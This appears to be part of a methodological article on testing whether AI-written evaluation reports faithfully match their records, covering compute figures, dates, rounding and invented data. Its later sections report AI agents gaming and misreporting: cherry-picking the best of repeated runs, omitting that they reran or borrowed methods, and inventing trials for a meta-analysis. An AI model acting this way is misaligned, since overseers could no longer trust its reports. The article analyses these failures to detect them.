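| 42 passed, 2 of them on a rerun | Supported for the final attempts | Supported for the final attempts | Not supported |

All four logs contain the number 42, so a checker that only searches for 42 would accept the first claim every time. The most useful source swap therefore keeps the total the same and moves tests between categories. Changing "42 passed" to "39 passed, 3 skipped" catches a model that uses only the number of tests collected, and changing "3 skipped" to "3 failed" catches one that treats all tests that didn't pass the same way.

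A tester who lowers the number of passes must record the missing tests as skipped or failed. If 39 passes become 36, the log could have six skipped tests, or three skipped and three failed. "No test failed" is correct only in the first version, so the tester must choose a version before scoring the report.

A report that gives only a rise in benchmark accuracy can also hide where the improvement came from. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes an automated search for settings that would raise a small model's score. The search selected a "rescue", a second call to the model whenever the first had nearly reached its text limit, and the improvement held up on new data. Audits later found that the starting setup had produced no readable answer to any of the 556 questions in a corrected re-evaluation. The improvement came from questions that setup had left without a readable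 answer.

A model-written evaluation report should give the number of questions asked, the number with a readable answer and the number correct. If the evaluated model gets 300 of 500 questions right and 400 of its answers are readable, its accuracy is 60% of all questions and 75% of readable answers. A tester can change the number of readable answers to 350 and leave the other two counts alone. Accuracy on all questions should stay at 60% and accuracy on readable answers should rise to 85.7%, so the test will show if the writing model confuses the two denominators.

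### Compute figures

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it took to train a model. Companies often don't publish it, so other people estimate it, usually with the approximation

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in training. The 6 comes from counting operations. Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

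For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this gives

$$6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times (1 \times 10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{25}$$

If the token count is 8 trillion instead, the estimate falls by only a fifth, to $9.6 \times 10^{24}$, but that takes it below a legal threshold. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and so places extra duties on its provider. The European Commission can amend that figure, so a checker should use the threshold in force on the date the claim refers to.

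With 200 billion parameters, the estimate reaches $10^{25}$ at about 8.33 trillion tokens. Changing the token count to 8.5 trillion should therefore change the number in the report but not the statement that the model is above $10^{25}$, while changing it to 8 trillion should change both. Rounding can hide the difference, because $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ and $9.6 \times 10^{24}$ are both $1 \times 10^{25}$ to one significant digit. A report that gives the figure as "about $10^{25}$ operations" would read the same before and after the change to 8 trillion.

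Writers also express compute in different units, so a checker has to convert before it compares. A petaFLOP/s-day is what a machine that does $10^{15}$ operations a second completes in a day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations. The estimate of $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations is about 139,000 petaFLOP/s-days. The checker also has to know which parameters to count, because some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and $N$ then means the part in use. If the model above used 20 billion of its 200 billion parameters per token, the estimate would be $1.2 \times 10^{24}$. A good control is to change the total number of parameters but not the number in use, which shouldn't change the estimate.

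The power of ten needs its own check because it's easy to overlook. In an example from Aarnes and Setty, the evidence puts a company's revenue at 5,000,000 dollars, and a model accepts a claim of "fifty million dollars". *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) audits the numbers that three AI agents reported from US company filings, and it deliberately checks scale separately from digits. Its value check accepts a claim that differs from the printed number by any power of 1,000. When Claude Opus 5.5 read a column of dollars as thousands and turned \$542 into "\$0.54 million", the digits passed, and a separate check on what the number refers to caught the wrong unit. Separate checks help to diagnose an error, but a checker with only the value check would treat $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ and $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ as equal.

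A checker should apply the usual rounding rule, with no extra tolerance, even when the recorded figure is an uncertain estimate. Suppose an outside group estimates a model's training compute at $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, give or take a factor of 1.5, so the true figure could be anywhere from $8 \times 10^{24}$ to $1.8 \times 10^{25}$. A report that quotes this estimate still has to give $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, because the checker is testing whether the report copied the estimate correctly.

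A wider tolerance makes sense when the checker compares a claim with someone else's estimate. If each could be wrong by a factor of $k$ in either direction, the two can reasonably differ by a factor of up to $k^2$. For $k = 1.5$ that is 2.25, so the checker can fairly call a swapped figure wrong only if the swap changes it by more than a factor of 2.25. The swap from 10 to 8 trillion tokens changes it by a factor of 1.25, which is within the tolerance.

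Given the same uncertainty, an estimate between $8 \times 10^{24}$ and $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ supports saying that the model is "probably above" the $10^{25}$ threshold, but not stating flatly that it is above. For a clear reversal, the tester could use 30 trillion tokens in one record and 3 trillion in the other. The estimates are then $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ and $3.6 \times 10^{24}$, which differ only in the exponent and stay on opposite sides of the threshold even with an error of a factor of 1.5.

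### Dates

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 03/09/2026, which most British readers will read as 3 September and most American readers as 9 March. A checker should convert every date to one unambiguous form, such as 2026-09-03, and ask which convention applies when the source doesn't make it clear. Dates with a day above 12, such as 17/09/2026, can be read only one way, so they are better for a swap unless the tester wants to find out how the model reads ambiguous dates.

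Time zones can also shift a date by a day. Xu and Chen fixed the plan for one of their studies on 7 October 2026 at 00:28:49 UTC, when it was still 6 October at Stanford, where Xu works. A report could correctly give either date. Their paper writes another date as 2026-11-03, so a model that summarises it has to handle two formats within a page.

Aarnes and Setty tested whether checkers recognise numbers written in words. They left out dates but kept lengths of time such as "24 hours". For a date, changing the format is a more natural harmless control than writing the numbers in words.

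An evaluation has at least three dates that a report can confuse:

| Date | What happened | It can't come before |
|---|---|---|
| Run date | The evaluation ran | The tested version of the model existed |
| Release date | Customers could use the model | That version of the model existed |
| Publication date | The results appeared | The run had finished |

The run date can come before the release date because companies often give testers a model early. ARC Prize published its scores for Astra on the day the release began, so at least some of the testing probably happened before then. A checker that rejected every run date earlier than the release would wrongly flag many launch-day results.

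When a tester changes a date, everything that depends on it has to change too. For example, the record might date a run to 3 September and publication to 17 September, and the report might mention a two-week gap. If the tester moves the run to 10 September, the gap should become one week, and the tester also has to update the log timestamps and the name of any folder that includes the date. Moving a date by whole weeks keeps the day of the week the same, so the tester doesn't have to correct that. The run can't move past 17 September unless publication moves with it.

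Large changes to a value make poor tests. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o when Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a committee of the US House of Representatives. The document gave 1976, and GPT-4o's own answer was 1975. When they changed the document to 1965, GPT-4o adopted that year. When they changed it to 1899 or 2053, GPT-4o went back to 1975. With 1987 in the document, it answered 1977, which matched neither the document nor its own first answer.

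Sometimes the order of two dates matters more than either date. Xu and Chen fixed the plans for four studies before the main test runs. In the fourth study, they hadn't recorded certain file fingerprints before the first of those runs, so they downgraded all its results from confirmatory to descriptive. A tester could move the timestamp for such a record by an hour, from just after the start of the first run to just before it. A report that copied the new time correctly but still called the results descriptive would not reflect the change in their status. As a control, the tester could move the timestamp by an hour without crossing the start of the run, which should leave the status unchanged.

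A date can also change the meaning of another number. Large US investment managers list their holdings on Form 13F. As Zhu and colleagues explain, filings before 3 January 2023 give values in thousands of dollars, and later ones give them in dollars. A printed 500 means \$500,000 in a December 2022 filing and \$500 in a February 2023 one. If a tester moves the filing date across that cutoff and changes nothing else, the correct dollar value changes by a factor of a thousand.

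A report can use a number from the wrong period without stating a wrong date. When asked how much of Microsoft's long-term debt was due within a year at the end of fiscal 2026, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave 7,832, which came from the first-quarter filing. The year-end figure was 9,227. The same mistake is possible with evaluation records whenever someone retests a model after an update.

### Changes too small to see

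If a report gives a score to one decimal place, changing the recorded value changes the printed number only if the new value rounds differently. Any value strictly between 62.65 and 62.75 prints as 62.7, so a change from 62.66 to 62.74 doesn't show, while a change from 62.74 to 62.76, a quarter of the size, turns 62.7 into 62.8. It is safest to move the recorded value by at least one full unit in the last digit the report is likely to give, because that always changes the printed number.

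Averages make this harder. If a report gives the mean of $n$ scores to $d$ decimal places, changing one score by $\Delta$ moves the mean by $\Delta/n$, so the change is certain to show only when

$$\Delta \ge n \times 10^{-d}$$

Shifting a mean by 0.1 takes a one-point change to one of ten scores, or a 5.5-point change to one of 55 game scores. If a tester changes one of the 55 game scores by three points and the report gives the same mean to one decimal place, the report may still be correct.

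Calculations from rounded numbers need some tolerance too. Suppose the recorded scores are 68.24% and 65.16%, which differ by 3.08 points, or 3.1 when rounded. A writer given only a table with 68.2% and 65.2% will get 3.0. Each rounded score may be off by up to 0.05, so the difference between two of them may be off by up to 0.1. A checker that has both the table and the full results should accept either answer, or the report should state which it used. For ratios, the easiest method is to calculate the highest and lowest values the rounding allows. Astra's 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness give a ratio of 8.04, but the unrounded scores could give anything from 7.98 to 8.10, so the ratio should be reported as "about eight times" rather than to two decimals.

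### Calculated values need a formula

A calculated number may not appear in the record, so the tester has to know its formula to work out the right answer after a swap. Suppose a model attempts 300 tasks and solves 240, at a total cost of \$960. The cost is \$4.00 per solved task and \$3.20 per attempted task. If the total changes to \$1,080, the right answers become \$4.50 and \$3.60. A report that gives "\$4.50 per task" has used the new total, but a tester who expected the cost per attempted task would mark it wrong.

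A calculation can be done correctly and still give the wrong answer. For a calculated claim, Zhu and colleagues check that each input matches its source and that the agent's own formula gives the claimed result. They then check whether the inputs and formula were right for the question. Across the three agents, 394 claims passed the value check but failed the check on what the number refers to. In 179 of these, the only fault was that a correctly executed calculation gave a different result from the reference answer.

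Source swaps are especially likely to miss errors in totals. GPT-6 Astra reported that an investment group called Point72 held 256 shares of the games company Take-Two. One of the group's firms did hold 256, but the total across three firms was 2,854,645. A source swap that changed only the 256 would change the reported number as expected, so the tester would miss the error. Changing one of the other two holdings would show that the report had left it out. Similarly, for an average over three runs of an evaluation, the tester should change each run's result in turn and check that the average moves by a third as much.

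A reported difference can also have the wrong direction. Zhu and colleagues' value check doesn't compare signs with the reference answer. Of the 350 claims about a change that passed this check and stated a direction, 20 had the direction wrong, and all 20 failed the other check. For an evaluation report, the simplest test is a swap that makes the other model lead by the same amount. The report should keep the same number and change only the words around it.

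### Why a search for formulas excuses almost anything

If the report doesn't give a formula, a checker could combine the numbers in the evidence in different ways and accept the claim if any combination gives the claimed number. Tesseract Academy tried this, and it failed badly.

Tesseract Academy published its study on its own website without naming individual authors. The study used FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, with answers that people had already labelled as correct, incorrect or a refusal. Of the 1,617 answers that gave a figure, the check flagged 638 because the figure wasn't on the cited page. Judging by the labels, about 290 of those were wrong, so more of the flags were false alarms than real errors. Many good answers in finance are calculated, and of the 51 questions whose reference answer was a number, 32 had an answer that appeared nowhere in the cited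 evidence.

The share of wrong answers that the check caught fell from 57.4% to 0.4% with an exception for answers whose figures could be produced by simple arithmetic on the cited numbers. The exception made sense, but it covered 629 of the 638 answers (98.6%), including nearly all the wrong ones.

Counting the possible formulas explains why. Take a page with 69 different numbers, the typical count in the study. Dividing each number by each of the others gives $69 \times 68 = 4{,}692$ ratios, and half of them are below 1. There are only 1,000 percentages with one decimal place between 0 and 100. If the ratios are spread evenly, the chance that at least one of them matches any given percentage is

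$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1{,}000}\right)^{2{,}346} \approx 0.90$$

Allowing two steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on three different numbers, instead of division alone, gives about five million formulas, though many are duplicates. With so many formulas, finding one that fits is almost no evidence of how the model got its number. Testing decoys would quickly expose the problem, since the same search would also find a formula for a value one or two digits away.

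Tesseract Academy calls reconstruction "anti-informative" because 45.8% of the answers with a matching formula were wrong, compared with 22.2% of those without one. But the second group has only nine answers, two of them wrong, and a 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 6% to 55%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that answers with a matching formula are more likely to be wrong.

A check that tested only the formula the model wrote out, with no option to choose a more convenient one, worked better. When the arithmetic didn't give the stated result, the answer was wrong 91% of the time. This happened in only 1.4% of answers, so the check catches few errors.

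Choosing the formula before looking at the answer has the same advantage. *VeriFin* (2026), a system for checking financial claims, takes its formula from an independent source, such as a definition in the filing or a list of standard measures. Each input must then match the right concept, period and unit. *FinVerify* (2026) also checks that the inputs are comparable and that the calculation uses the correct financial definition, and it can abstain instead of accepting or rejecting. In some of its tests, it has only a bare number and must reconstruct the calculation, but the requirement to identify a recognised financial concept should rule out most accidental formulas.

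Evaluation reports could easily include a short list of definitions, because most of their calculations are simple. The list could define "pass rate" as passed tests divided by collected tests, and "cost per task" as total cost divided by tasks attempted. The checker would then have one expected answer for each claim.

When the tester can have the report written again, a source swap can also distinguish the formula behind a number from one that matches it by coincidence. If the run that cost \$960 also took 1,200 minutes, then 4.00 is both the cost in dollars per solved task and the time in minutes per attempted task, and a formula search would find both. If the tester then raises the cost to \$1,080 and leaves the time unchanged, a report based on cost will give 4.50, while one based on time will still give 4.00.

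## When the record is wrong, incomplete or revised

Every swap test treats the record as correct. If the record is misleading, a model can still pass a source swap by copying it, and a checker can pass a claim swap by approving the copy.

A report is *faithful* if it matches the record, and a result is *sound* if the evaluation measured what the report describes. Even a faithful report can mislead readers about the result because of invented data, selective reporting, omissions or later revisions.

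### Invented data in a correct calculation

Suppose someone asks an agent for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies into one estimate. The agent finds three published trials, each with an effect of 0.10 and a standard error of 0.20. It then types six more "trials" into its program, each with an effect of 0.40 and a standard error of 0.10. A common method weights each effect $\theta_i$ by how precise it is:

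$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum w_i\theta_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\text{SE}_i^2}, \qquad \text{SE}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum w_i}}$$

The three real trials alone give 0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.33, so they don't establish any effect. All nine together give 0.37, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.44. The invented trials have 89% of the weight and make the estimate look precise.

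The program saves an estimate of 0.37 to a result file, and the report copies it. Six of the trials behind that estimate don't exist, but neither of the following tests would reveal this. If a tester changes one of the invented effects from 0.40 to 0.10 and reruns the program, the estimate falls to 0.32, and a faithful writer will report 0.32. If the tester changes 0.37 to 0.42 in the finished report, a good checker will reject it.

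Alfaqeeh and colleagues don't accept an agent's code as evidence for a number, but they do accept the result file containing the code's output, even if the inputs were made up.

Made-up data can be legitimate. One of the research problems that Lee and colleagues set is to find a method that reconstructs synthetic functions faster than two existing methods, which requires made-up functions. The fault in the meta-analysis is its claim to have pooled nine published trials. A tester can use a claim swap to see whether a checker flags that kind of wording, by changing "simulated" to "published" in a correct report on simulated data.

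To catch this, the checker has to examine the program that produced the result file, along with the program's inputs. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, built an AI judge that can do part of this checking. They collected 800 runs in which agents attempted research tasks based on published papers. For each run, the judge gets the code, logs, data files and report. It can run code, and it must support every complaint with evidence such as a log line, a file name or an exact value.

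On 50 runs labelled by experts, the judge found 80.7% of the failures, while a language model that read only the transcript found 63.5%. The files probably account for much of that gap, since some failures don't show up in the report. But the judge also had a detailed rubric and a program that sent back weak analyses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the files.

A judge like this could discover that the agent typed six trials into a program without a source. If the agent had added plausible citations, someone would have had to look up the trials.

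### The best of many runs

Selective reporting doesn't require invented data. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI of whether agents can discover a new machine-learning technique. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each (a GPU-hour is an hour's use of one chip used to train models) to develop a training method that beat a strong baseline. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a published technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

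When Fable and Sol struggled to make progress, both agents reran nearly identical training runs. Some scored higher by chance, and according to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents submitted the best result for each dataset. The transcripts show that both models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model in training). In its write-up, Fable mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion.

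Assessed generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope, the figure was 15%. Fable's technique didn't improve performance.

InnovationEval has used only one comparison technique so far, so it doesn't show how common this behaviour is. The behaviour may also vary between models. Prime Intellect, a company that ran a similar test of AI research without internet access, found large differences in how models interpret noisy results.

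The effect of picking the best run is easy to estimate. Suppose an agent makes a useless change to a model and then trains it several times. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best one will exceed the true average by this much:

| Number of runs | Average advantage of the best run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
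| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |

Picking the best result separately for each dataset inflates the average more than picking the single best run. With ten runs on four datasets, and independent variation of the same size on each, choosing the run with the best overall average adds about 1.5 points to that average. Choosing the best run on each dataset adds 3.1 points, and the four scores may not all come from the same trained model.

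Swap tests can't reveal that a record contains only the best run. Suppose model A was run ten times and only its best score, 72.6%, was saved. If a test changes the score in the writer's source to 70.8%, the writer will report 70.8%, and a checker with the original record will reject that number. Both respond correctly, even though the other nine scores are missing from the record.

A source swap can be more informative when the record includes all ten runs. Suppose the second-best score is 71.8% and the tester lowers the best run's score from 72.6% to 66.0%. A writer reporting that particular run will give 66.0%, while one that picks the highest score will give 71.8%. The tester can also change "the best of ten runs scored 72.6%" to "ten runs averaged 72.6%" in the claim. The number stays the same, so this tests whether the checker examines how the writer combined the runs.

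### Missing runs and missing caveats

A claim swap can only test claims that the report makes. If a report gives the result of one run and never mentions the other nine, the tester has no number to replace, and the checker has no claim to reject.

A source swap can miss an important omission. If the tester changes the score of an unreported run from 64% to 30%, the report will stay the same. That was the desired result in the control described earlier, because changing an irrelevant row shouldn't affect the claim. But the run could also be one the report should have included. The tester can't distinguish these cases without deciding in advance what the report should include.

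The write-ups in InnovationEval misled by omission. According to Owen and Bye, they weren't directly untrue, but they left out that the methods were unhelpful, already existed, or both. Epoch later tested GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Astra never mentioned SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Changing the score in its write-up wouldn't reveal where the method came from.

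A tester can adapt the swap by adding or removing information. To test the writer, the tester could add a line to the record saying that the grading program crashed on 40 of the 500 tasks, then see whether the new report includes it. To test the checker, the tester could delete that caveat from a complete report and see whether the checker flags the omission. The checker needs a list of required information so that it doesn't have to guess which details matter. Lee and colleagues tell agents in advance what their papers, code and logs must include, and grade completeness separately from integrity.

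### A correct number from an old version

A record can also change after someone has written a report from it. Suppose the log of 500 tasks first gives model A 357 passes, or 71.4%. The testers later find that the grading program marked six correct answers as wrong, so they rescore the run and A now has 363 passes, or 72.6%. A report that gives 71.4% still matches the first version of the record but no longer matches the current one.

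A source swap still shows whether the writer uses the record it has, but a claim swap is less reliable because the correct verdict depends on the version of the record. A checker given the old record will accept 71.4% and reject 72.6%, although 72.6% is now the better figure. If it is given both versions without dates, it could reasonably accept either number.

Comparisons can also mix versions. Suppose the same grading error marked six of model B's passes as failures, and correcting it raises B's score from 68.2% to 69.4%. A leads by 3.2 points in both versions, but a writer who compares A's new score with B's old one will report a lead of 4.4 points, even though both scores come from official files.

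When a result has been revised, a claim about it has to identify the version, for example "72.6%, as rescored on 20 March". The record should keep the old files with a note of what changed and why. The note matters because if the revision corrected an error, nobody should keep using the old score, but if it introduced a new edition of the benchmark, the old score is still right for the old edition.

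Alfaqeeh and colleagues published the old and new figures side by side when one annotator's labels changed. Doing this also means that readers don't have to compare archived copies the way Fortune did with OpenAI's launch post for Astra.

### Logging every run

A log of every run is the most direct protection against selective reporting. The program that starts the runs should record each one's date, code version, settings, seed and result. If the agent writes the log, it can leave out the same runs that it leaves out of the report.

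According to a survey cited by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, developers of AI-scientist systems rarely release the seeds, action histories and intermediate results needed to check their findings. Epoch discovered the reruns because it could read the transcripts. Someone with only Sol's write-up could not have known about them.

A log can't show a run that never happened. The "41/41" completion check described earlier passed because it used the same list as the program that had omitted four experiments. To catch such omissions, someone has to compare the log with a plan that the agent set beforehand and can't edit.

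### Rerunning the work

A saved seed lets someone repeat a run with the same random choices. The results may still differ slightly, because chips that do many calculations at once may add numbers in a different order, and rounding makes the total depend on that order. Before repeating a run, the tester should decide how close the new result has to be to the recorded one.

What a rerun can reveal depends on what changes:

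| What the tester repeats | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Same code, data and seed | Someone edited the saved result, or the code no longer produces it |
| Same code and data, new seeds | The published score came from a lucky run |
| Same data, new code written from the description | The original code has a bug, or the description omits a choice |
| New data | The original data were invented or unrepresentative |

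Rerunning the meta-analysis with the same code and data would give 0.37 every time, because the invented trials are part of the program. Only a check against the published trials would reveal them.

*Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, a study of astronomy papers, shows how hard it can be to repeat an analysis from its description. According to *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the researchers applied 12 predefined analyses to the same dataset. The analyses differed in how they selected objects, masked parts of the sky, and corrected the parallax, the apparent shift in an object's position used to calculate its distance. Their estimates of a spatial scale ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one matched the published value of about 2.70.

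The paper had stated the necessary correction, adding 0.02 milliarcseconds to the parallax, but the AI agents didn't recognise its importance until they saw its effect. Such a small correction can matter because distance in kiloparsecs is roughly one divided by the parallax in milliarcseconds. For a measured parallax of 0.30 milliarcseconds, the correction lowers the distance from 3.33 to 3.13 kiloparsecs.

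The researchers didn't use the published value to choose settings or decide when to stop. If they had, a match would have been weak evidence, since someone who tries enough analyses can often get close to a given number. Even a match reached without using the published value may be a coincidence. A mismatch doesn't prove the original paper wrong, either. In 11 of the 13 *Nature* papers they examined, the researchers found ambiguities that kept them from settling on one procedure.

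### Numbers that can't be right

Reviewers can detect some errors without the record. In psychology, a program called statcheck recalculates p-values from the test statistics printed beside them. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Suppose a report compares models A and B and gives $z = 1.10$ and $p = 0.03$. In a standard two-sided test, a $z$ of 1.10 gives a $p$ of about 0.27, so at least one of the printed numbers is wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recount that statcheck's developers checked about 250,000 p-values this way and found a mismatch in roughly half the papers.

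The GRIM test, which Brown and Heathers published in 2017, checks whether a mean is possible for the stated sample size. It works when the underlying data are whole numbers. A pass rate qualifies because each task counts as 0 or 1. For a percentage $m$ with one decimal place and $n$ tasks, there must be a whole number of passes $k$ such that

$$\left|\frac{100k}{n} - m\right| \le 0.05$$

Suppose a report gives A's pass rate on 500 tasks as 71.5%. With 357 passes the rate is 71.4%, and with 358 it is 71.6%, so 71.5% is impossible. The program may have silently dropped a task that crashed, since 357 out of 499 rounds to 71.5%. If so, the test detects an omission that a swap would miss.

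A correct number can also fail GRIM if the report describes the metric wrongly. Astra's 62.7% on the 55 Semi-Private games of ARC-AGI-3 can't be the share of games it solved, because 34 games would be 61.8% and 35 would be 63.6%. The score is real, but it is an average of efficiency scores that aren't whole numbers.

The test gets weaker as the sample grows. There are 1,001 percentages with one decimal place from 0 to 100. With 55 tasks, only 56 of them are possible, so a random wrong value would fail about 94% of the time. With 500 tasks, 501 are possible and about half of the wrong values would pass. With 1,000 or more tasks, every value is possible.

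Even in a small sample, GRIM can't detect a real score attached to the wrong model. B's 68.2% is a possible score for A, because both attempted 500 tasks. The best of ten runs would also pass, as would the meta-analysis, because its estimate and interval follow correctly from the nine inputs.

### Letting a program insert the numbers

A model can write the name of an entry in the result file, such as `model_A.with_tools.pass_rate`, instead of typing "71.4%". A program then replaces the name with the recorded value. This prevents copying errors and links each number to its source. Calculated values can work the same way if a script computes and saves them. When someone corrects the record, the program can update every number in the report.

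Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect this to remove most of the misattribution they found, but that may be optimistic. Inserting a value guarantees that it comes from the named entry, but that entry may still be the wrong one for the sentence. A writer that confuses A's runs with and without tools can insert the wrong pass rate, or it can insert the standard deviation where the sentence describes the mean.

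A source swap would not detect these errors either. The program updates every inserted number when its entry changes, so the follow rate is 100% even if every number is in the wrong sentence. The informative test is to change the entry name and leave the sentence alone. If A's runs with and without tools both scored 71.4%, linking the claim to the wrong run leaves the printed report unchanged, but the checker should still reject the link.

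The named entries make misattribution easier to detect. A reviewer can check "Model A with tools" against `model_A.without_tools.pass_rate` without searching through the logs, and a simple program could flag many such mismatches. This depends on descriptive names, since a link to `result_17` would not show which model was tested or whether it had tools.

The words around the number need checking too. Suppose the report states that A is ahead of B, and a later correction lowers A's score from 71.4% to 66.2% while B's stays at 68.2%. The program will update the percentage but leave "ahead" in place. To prevent this, it could also choose the word based on the recorded scores, or block the report until someone rewrites the sentence.
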